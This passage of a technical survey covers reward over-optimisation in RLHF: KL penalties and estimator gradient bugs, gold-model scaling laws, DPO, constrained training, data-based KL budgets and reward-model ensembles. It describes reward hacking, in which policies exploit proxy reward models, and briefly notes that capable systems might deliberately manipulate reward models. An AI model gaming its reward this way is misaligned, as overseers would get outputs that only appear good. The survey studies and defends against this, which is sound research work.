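At the optimum, a response that is a thousand times rarer than another under the reference becomes equally likely once its score is higher by $\beta \log 1000$, or $6.9\beta$. With Stiennon's coefficient of 0.05, that is a lead of 0.35 points. Their reward model's scores were log-odds of human preference, so this lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 59 per cent. With Ziegler's coefficient of 0.03, the lead is 0.21 points, on a scale where the reference policy's own outputs had a standard deviation of 1. Quite small errors in the score could therefore overcome a thousandfold difference in probability. Multiplying all the scores by ten would make the same $\beta$ ten times weaker.

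Training usually stops before the policy reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised reward. Ziegler and colleagues estimated this optimum for their artificial reward by sampling many continuations from the reference and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After the 2 million continuations of a normal run, PPO's reward was still well below the optimum for the same KL divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. Stopping early therefore also limits how far the policy moves from the reference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that adding an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at the same distance from the reference.

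The penalty also applies to changes in the policy that don't affect quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers gave similar ratings to PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average reward, although the PPO policies were further from the reference.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results to sum to 1. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. Training moves the policy towards this posterior by reducing $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which statisticians call variational inference.

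On this reading, the pretrained model's probabilities describe what plausible text looks like, and the reward is evidence about which plausible text people want. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of that evidence. A large $\beta$ makes the update modest, while a value near zero makes the evidence nearly conclusive and puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring response. A policy without a penalty therefore loses its variety even if the reward is perfectly accurate, because any probability it gives to the second-best answer lowers its expected reward.

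The Bradley-Terry model assigns each response a strength of $e^r$. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by that strength once when $\beta = 1$, and twenty times when $\beta = 0.05$, as if twenty independent judges had each provided the same evidence. But the score comes from a single reward model, and its errors are repeated each time the score is counted, so a Bayesian who treated it as twenty independent pieces of evidence would be overconfident.

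The Bayesian reading also shows a weakness in the method. The posterior depends on the likelihood, $e^{r/\beta}$, which gives the reward model's score the same weight whether the response is of a familiar kind or unlike any in its training data. A more careful Bayesian treatment would count the score as weaker evidence when the response is unfamiliar. The prior helps only to the extent that unfamiliar responses are also improbable under the reference policy.

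### Computing the penalty token by token

A language model gives a response's probability as the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio for a whole response is a sum with one term per token:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Suppose the policy assigns the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and the reference assigns them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.3. The terms are 0.69, 0 and 0.69, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the total penalty is 0.07 points. The reward model scores only the finished response, so a common implementation subtracts each token's share of the penalty at that token and adds the score at the end.

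A term can be negative, when the policy makes a token less likely than the reference did, and a sum over one response is a noisy estimate of the divergence. Practitioners therefore use three estimators, known as K1, K2 and K3. K1 is the plain log-ratio. K2 is half its square, and K3 adds a correction that averages to zero:

$$K_1 = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2, \qquad K_3 = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1.$$

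Suppose a prompt has two possible one-token answers, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. The true KL divergence of the policy from the reference is then 0.0201 nats.

| Estimator | Value when the policy answers A | Value when it answers B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.0201 |
| K2 | 0.0166 | 0.0249 | 0.0199 |
| K3 | 0.0157 | 0.0269 | 0.0201 |

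K1 is unbiased, but each sample is off by about ten times the quantity it estimates. K2 varies much less but is slightly biased. K3 also varies little, and it is unbiased and never negative, which makes it attractive for monitoring how far a policy has moved. Single-sample estimates from all three are less accurate when the policies are far apart.

Developers must also decide where to put the KL estimate. Ziegler, Stiennon and Ouyang subtracted it from the reward, so the optimiser treated the penalty as part of the reward for choosing a token. GRPO adds K3 to the loss and differentiates it directly. The two placements look interchangeable because both estimate the same divergence on average.

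### Wrong gradients in common implementations

Tang and Munos (2025) proved in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that placing a KL estimate in the loss is not interchangeable with placing it in the reward. Training uses the gradient of the divergence rather than its value, and changing the policy changes both the number that the estimator attaches to each response and how often the policy produces that response. Software that differentiates an estimate in the loss accounts only for the first effect, because it treats the sampled responses as fixed. Placing the estimate in the reward accounts only for the second. The correct gradient is the sum of both.

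In the example with two answers, a single weight, the log-odds of A, controls the policy. The policy favours A slightly too much, so a correct penalty should push the weight down. The true gradient is 0.097. The table shows the average gradient from each of the five combinations. For four of them, it also shows the results that Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) got from training language models in *A Comedy of Estimators*.

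| Estimator and placement | Average gradient in the example (correct value 0.097) | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.097 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K2 in the loss | 0.097 | Not tested |
| K3 in the reward | −0.003 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 0.100 | Stable |

When K1 is used in the loss, its gradient averages zero, so it adds noise to training without imposing a KL penalty. Raising $\beta$ only increases the noise. K2 has the correct gradient when used in the loss, even though it is the only one of the three estimators that is biased.

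K3 in the reward has the wrong sign in this example. K3 is larger for answers, such as B, that the policy gives less often than the reference does. Subtracting it therefore lowers B's reward more than A's and moves the policy further from the reference.

K3 in the loss, the version in GRPO, comes close to the right value here but for a different reason. Tang and Munos showed that for a single choice its average gradient is that of the opposite divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. When the two policies are close, the directions nearly agree. When they are far apart, the two penalties lead to different policies, because the opposite divergence has the optimum

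$$\pi^*_{\text{rev}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Applying this formula to the earlier example with three responses gives a poor result for the defence:

| $\beta$ | Faulty answer under the intended penalty | Faulty answer under the opposite divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 65% |
| 1 | 21% | 82% |
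| 0.5 | 98% | 91% |

The opposite divergence averages over the reference's responses, of which only one in a thousand is the faulty one. It penalises the policy for making ordinary answers rare, but hardly at all for making a rare answer common. To hold the faulty answer to 2 per cent, $\beta$ must be nearly 6 instead of 2. The comparison is only a rough guide to real systems, which write many tokens and stop training before they reach an optimum.

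In long responses, an early token also affects which tokens come later, and so how much divergence accumulates afterwards. A penalty computed one token at a time in the loss leaves out this effect. In the correct gradient, each token's term is multiplied by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. A penalty in the reward produces this sum automatically, because reinforcement learning already credits each token with its later consequences.

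Tang and Munos found the faulty constructions in the published pseudocode for GRPO and in widely used open-source projects, including TRL and Open Instruct. They called the use of K3 in the loss a bug. Another group working at the same time described the same effect but treated it as a design choice.

Whether the error matters depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the known answer. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached about the same reward at each KL divergence, while K1 in the loss needed more divergence to reach the same reward at any $\beta$. They then tested a large distance by training the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, with the divergence as the only objective. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence steadily, K3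 in the loss made little progress, and gradients that covered the whole response did best.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with several values of $\beta$. Putting K1 in the loss made the Qwen model unstable at coefficients of 0.1 and 1, and the Llama model unstable at every coefficient they tried except 0.1. Putting K1 in the reward, the only one of their four configurations with an unbiased gradient, produced models that did better on mathematics and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. This is a larger benefit than Tang and Munos found at small distances, but Tang and Munos compared reward during training at equal divergence, while Shah and colleagues compared accuracy on separate tests.

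Using K1 in the reward guarantees an unbiased gradient only if the policy being trained generated the responses. Many large training systems save time by generating responses with a slightly older copy of the policy, and then none of the four configurations has an unbiased gradient. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty could still help stabilise such training.

Neither paper measured over-optimisation, because the reinforcement-learning experiments in both used verifiable rewards and had no separate true score that could fall. Their results still affect how to interpret experiments that did measure it. If the code placed the KL estimate in the loss, a finding that the KL penalty failed to prevent reward hacking, or that removing it made no difference, may be about the opposite divergence or no penalty at all.

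## Measuring over-optimisation against a known true score (2022 onwards)

To find where the true score peaks, researchers have to measure it at many points during optimisation, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true scores.

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. The researchers sampled pairs of responses to InstructGPT's prompts and used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs, marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-n, and recorded the proxy and gold scores during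 optimisation. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

They deliberately made the gold model larger than any proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which tested ensembles in the same set-up, explains that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, so the proxy should be unable to capture the gold model fully either.

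### Two curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple curve in $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are coefficients fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors later pull it down. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty.

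The researchers chose these formulas by trying several, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because they settled on it after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats) and it then predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula was not tested this way, and it probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$.

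The peak of each curve is where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n this gives

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\max} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta},$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\max} = \beta d.$$

The table works these out for some illustrative coefficients, which do not come from the experiments.

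| Method | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak | KL at which the whole gain has gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 16 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 148 |

In the first row, best-of-n peaks at about 150 samples per prompt and loses its whole gain only at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning can reach 55 nats just by training for longer. Its peak also moves more than best-of-n's when the proxy improves, because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. Lowering $\beta$ by a fifth nearly triples the KL divergence at which training should stop, so a KL limit that suits one reward model may be badly wrong for another.

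### The effect of size and data

With larger proxies, the true score peaked higher and further from the initial policy. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's number of parameters, though for reinforcement learning Gao and colleagues could keep $\alpha$ the same for every proxy and let only $\beta$ fall as the proxies grew.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. A proxy that guesses at random has a validation loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The researchers could not find a clean formula linking the amount of data to the coefficients.

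Policy size mattered less than they had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. They tried only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but the two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

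### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues switched the KL penalty off in all these runs because they found that it was, in effect, a form of early stopping. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, with several penalty weights, and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence. The runs all followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but its gold score there was no better than that of an unpenalised policy at the same divergence.

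At a given divergence, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised runs. The penalised objective favours this because its optimum has the highest proxy score possible for its divergence. But the gold score did not rise with the proxy score, so the penalty widened the gap between them.

Early stopping can still prevent harm, because ending training near the peak gold score keeps most of the gain. But a developer without a gold score does not know where that peak is, and choosing a penalty weight is no easier than choosing when to stop.

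The researchers warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. An implementation error like the one Tang and Munos described is unlikely to explain it, because the penalty was part of the reward and the divergence levelled off when the penalty was strong. The result may not extend to penalties whose reference policy changes during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically resetting the reference to the current policy worked better than keeping the original reference and weakening the penalty.

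### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new labels as the policy moves and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, and each new reward model is as accurate around its own starting policy as the first one was. The total gold score is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k),$$

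which is $\beta d \log k$ more than a single round achieves over the same distance. At the peak in the third row of the table, a second round would raise the gold score from 1.36 to 2.30. Going from three rounds to four would add only 0.39. The formula must fail once the rounds become very short, since it predicts unlimited gains.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and smaller proxies. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and most versions of the method improved little after the third. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting each round from the original supervised model was reliable, while policies that continued from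 an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover. The formula leaves out this failure to recover, because it assumes that every round starts afresh with the same coefficients.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the recorded comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It uses the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty to write the reward as $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, where $\beta$ is once more the penalty weight. In a reward model's training loss the term with $Z$ cancels, which leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the reference:

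$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right).$$

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation happens even when there is no proxy reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty weights. Besides DPO, they tested IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively. In place of the gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

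With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty usually did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning curve from 2022 fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so these results don't show which of the two formulas is better.

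The smallest models moved furthest from the reference and began to deteriorate almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so the result fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. It need not contradict the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters.

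The decline has a different cause from the one in ordinary reinforcement learning. The loss depends only on responses in the dataset, which are a tiny part of what the policy could write. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares C with anything. If the reference gives A and B equal probabilities, any policy that does the same minimises the loss, whether it splits its answers evenly between A and B or gives them 1 per cent each and answers C the rest of the time. If C is rare under the reference, the KL term in the original objective would heavily penalise the second policy, but the loss on a finite dataset does not. When the researchers trained small networks on a toy version of this problem, substantial probability moved to sequences absent from the data.

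The usual training statistics did little to predict over-optimisation. Among models of the same size, a policy's accuracy in ranking the recorded pairs had almost no relation to its win rate. Policies trained with a length penalty still over-optimised, though at different points.

### Constraints that stop at a threshold

If the proxy is useful only up to a certain score, a developer could train towards that score and no further. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried this with GPT-2 on everyday dialogue. One reward measured how closely a reply matched the wording of the real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The true score was an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety.

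They first trained policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and found where the true score began to fall. They called these values proxy points. Combining the two rewards shifted the points, because the rewards were correlated and raising one also changed the other. Their most successful method then looked for the policy closest to the reference among those that hit both thresholds $\theta_i$. It did so by training on

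$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_i \xi_i\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] - \theta_i\big),$$

while adjusting the weights $\xi_i$. A weight rises while its reward is below the threshold and falls once the reward exceeds it. It can become negative, in which case training pushes the reward back down.

With a single reward and a positive $\xi$, dividing the expression by $\xi$ gives the ordinary KL-penalised objective with a penalty weight of $1/\xi$. The method therefore works much like the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used, except that it adjusts the penalty to reach a chosen reward instead of a chosen KL divergence. For one reward, it changes the stopping rule but not the set of optimal policies. It does more with several rewards, because optimisation of each can stop at its own threshold.

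The constrained policies scored higher than ordinary PPO, even though the researchers allowed each method ten preliminary tuning runs. They also held up better when training lasted three times as long. But setting the thresholds 10 per cent too low made the true score level off early, and setting them 10 per cent too high brought over-optimisation back.

Finding the thresholds requires the true score, which developers lack. Moskovitz and colleagues suggested occasionally pausing training to ask human evaluators, and they showed that a search during a single run could find good thresholds with fewer training steps. That search covered only two rewards and a small range of plausible values. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a learned reward model, and it too relied on a gold model to find the threshold.

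### How much KL divergence the data can support

A developer without a true score does at least know how many comparisons went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the gain from that number. In their model, every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats. However the developer uses the data, the expected gain in gold reward $\Delta$ obeys

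$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. The limit from the budget rests on a general inequality between the averages of a quantity under two distributions. Applied to the optimised policy and the reference, with $\mu$ as the reference's mean reward and any $t > 0$, it gives

$$t\Delta \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] \;\le\; K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

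Dividing by $t$ and setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which minimises the bound, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit from the data follows because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and contain no information about any others. On average, at most $2pM$ of these responses are relevant to the prompt. Even a developer who knew their exact rewards could only pick the best one, and the expected maximum of $N$ draws from this distribution is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

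Aouad and colleagues also constructed a case that comes close to the upper bound. They compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses to find their ranking. The policy then takes a random sample of about $e^K$ relevant responses and returns the best. For large budgets and datasets, the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound.

According to this result, the KL budget should be about $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget leaves information in the data unused and anything larger risks over-optimisation with no benefit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the budget by only 2.3 nats. With $p = 1$, the upper limit on the gain is $3.9\sigma$ for 1,000 comparisons and $4.9\sigma$ for 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in data raises it by about a quarter. Since $p$ is an idealisation that nobody has measured for a real system, the law is more useful for adjusting a budget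 that already works than for setting one from scratch.

It also does not show how steeply the true score falls beyond the budget. That depends on how far the reward model is from the best possible estimate of the reward given the data. If the proxy were that estimate, a larger budget would do no harm.

The researchers tested the dependence on $M$ using a 70-billion-parameter gold model based on Llama. They trained Qwen proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score. For the smallest proxies, the formula $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3 per cent for a formula with $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for one with $M$ itself.

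The results were similar when they reweighted the sampled responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty, and the fit remained good for the larger proxies. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the formula explained 95 to 96 per cent. The gold rewards were not normally distributed, so the pattern does not seem to depend on normality. The fit was also good from 600 comparisons upwards, which suggests that the earlier study's threshold of 2,000 does not apply generally.

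The evidence for the square root is weaker. A formula with plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent in the main test and did slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxies with noisy labels. The two formulas are almost linearly related over this range of $M$, and each fit used only ten proxies. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. In every case, the researchers used the gold scores to choose the best $n$, so the peaks show what a developer could gain by knowing exactly where to stop. They left policy training and human preferences to future work.

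### What a gold model can show about human judgement

A gold model lets researchers measure the gap between a proxy and a known target as often as they like. The basic shape of the curve does not depend on using a gold model, since Stiennon and colleagues had already found that human ratings rose and then fell as optimisation against the proxy increased. But the exact coefficients and budgets might depend on it, because a gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for people.

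Gao and colleagues print the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, according to a 12-million-parameter proxy, was "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The experiment was designed to detect this kind of failure. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model scored this 0.55, so it counts as an improvement on "A sponge" in the experiment, although most people would disagree.

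This second gap, between the labels and what people want, is the main limitation the researchers acknowledge. It also exists with human labellers, because they sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want. An experiment that defines the labels as the truth cannot detect it. The gold model and the proxies may also share errors, since all were versions of GPT-3. If they do, a policy can exploit a shared error without lowering the gold score, and the measured peak comes later than the true one. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the gold model and the proxies from different families.

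The choice of simulated judge can determine whether over-optimisation appears. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), training on human preferences led to over-optimisation, and so did training on simulated preferences that mixed 13 annotators and flipped some labels at random. Over-optimisation disappeared when plain GPT-4 preferences supplied both the training labels and the evaluation. It can still occur without label noise, since the 2022 experiments had none and the gold score still fell. But a method that looks safe against one consistent simulated judge may fail with people, who disagree with each other and make mistakes.

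Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They thought more capable systems might one day do so, and cautioned against extrapolating the curves to such systems.

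## Reward-model ensembles and disagreement penalties (2022 onwards)

A single reward model gives no indication of how reliable its score is, but an ensemble does. Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to differ more in their scores for responses unlike those in the training data, so developers can lower the reward where the scores differ widely.

### Why the scores spread out

The recorded comparisons only partly determine a reward model's scores. Many settings of its weights fit the comparisons about equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting values of the final layer and the random order of the data. Suppose that in nearly every recorded pair the longer summary is also the more accurate one. One model may rely on length and another on accuracy. Both will rank these pairs correctly, but they will score a long, inaccurate summary very differently.

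For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models to score summaries of Reddit posts. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the models ranked 71.4 per cent of held-out pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when the researchers trained a policy against one of the reward models, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs diverged as training went on, especially under a weak KL penalty.

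### Four scoring rules

Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the scores that $k$ reward models give to one response, with mean $\bar r$ and variance $s^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$. Four common ways to combine them are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda s^2, \qquad R_{\text{sd}} = \bar r - s.$$

The table applies these rules to three responses to the same prompt, each scored by five reward models.

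| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| B | 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 9.0 | 2.60 | 0.80 | −2.53 | −0.60 |
| C | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 2.94 |

A is a decent answer, and B is a poor one that the fifth model overrates by about 8 points. The mean selects B because an 8-point error in one of the five models adds 1.6 to the average. The other three rules select A, and the variance penalty does so for any $\lambda$ above 0.06.

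C is also a bad answer, but all five models overrate it in the same way. Its scores are as close together as A's, so no rule lowers them much, and every rule picks C.

Each rule has a weakness. The mean divides one model's error by the number of models, but scores have no upper limit, so a policy can still raise the mean by exploiting that model further. The minimum overrates a response only if every model does, and it has no coefficient to tune, but one model's mistake is enough to give an excellent answer a low score. With the variance penalty, the right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 and the variance by 100. Penalising the standard deviation instead avoids this problem, because it grows in proportion to the scores.

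A short calculation shows how much errors like C's limit an ensemble. Suppose that each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the mean then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right),$$

while the expected spread among the models is proportional to $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. If $\rho = 0.8$, five models reduce the error variance by 16 per cent, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 20 per cent. The shared part of the error adds nothing to the spread, so a disagreement penalty cannot respond to it.

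### Putting the scores on a common scale

Because the Bradley-Terry loss uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, two reward models can predict identical preferences while one scores every response 10 points lower. This offset is harmless with a single model, but it can defeat all the conservative rules for combining an ensemble's scores.

Subtracting 10 from every score the fifth model gives in the example leaves all five models' preferences unchanged. A's scores become 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and −8.0, and B's become 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and −1.0. The minimum now comes from the fifth model for both responses, so this rule picks B, which the faulty model scores higher. The variance penalty also picks B, with a score of 0.27 against −8.00 for A, because the offset makes the models appear to disagree about A.

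The offset can also differ from prompt to prompt, so subtracting one constant per model is not enough. Eisenstein and colleagues removed it during training by adding a small multiple of

$$\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) + r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)^2$$

to the loss. This term is smallest when the two scores in a pair lie equally far above and below zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, calls this centring a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Reward models trained on ratings of individual responses do not need it, because the ratings already fix the scale.

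### An early negative result

Reward models built on the same language model may be too similar for their disagreement to be useful. Gleave and Irving (2022) raised this concern in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* after testing ensembles for active learning, where developers label only the comparisons that should teach the model most. They made several copies of a pretrained language model, gave each a new random final layer, and trained each on a random half of the available comparisons between summaries. They then selected for labelling the 4,096 comparisons on which the copies disagreed most. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on comparisons picked at random.

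To find out why, they replaced the human labellers with a reward model whose preferences they knew exactly, then checked whether the members disagreed more on comparisons where the ensemble was further from the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. At 0.36, the highest correlation in any configuration, disagreement explained about 13 per cent of the variation in error.

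Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model caused the problem. Fine-tuning needs little data because it preserves most of what the model has already learned, but that also keeps the ensemble members alike. They recommended training several separate language models, or building uncertainty into the pretrained model itself. In earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, a similar active-learning method had reduced the number of labels needed on about three-quarters of the tasks, but the ensemble in that work did not share a pretrained language model.

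The study covered only summarisation and did not train a policy against the ensemble. It measured correlations on summaries already in the datasets. A defence against over-optimisation has to catch the extreme errors that an optimiser finds, and those may cause much larger disagreements, as B does in the example.

### Ensembles tested against a gold model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles as a defence in the gold-model set-up that Gao and colleagues had introduced. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and most of the proxies 44 million. The five members of each ensemble shared a pretrained model and a training set and differed only in random seed. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the labels at random, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

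The researchers first ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples per prompt. Ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance led to no over-optimisation in either case, but taking the mean led to some with noisy labels. The 75 per cent gain is partly due to comparing final scores, after the single model's results had passed their peak. A developer who had stopped earlier would have gained less by switching to an ensemble.

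In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score. Ensembles and KL penalties therefore work well together, since a more reliable reward lets the policy move further from the reference policy before its true score begins to fall.

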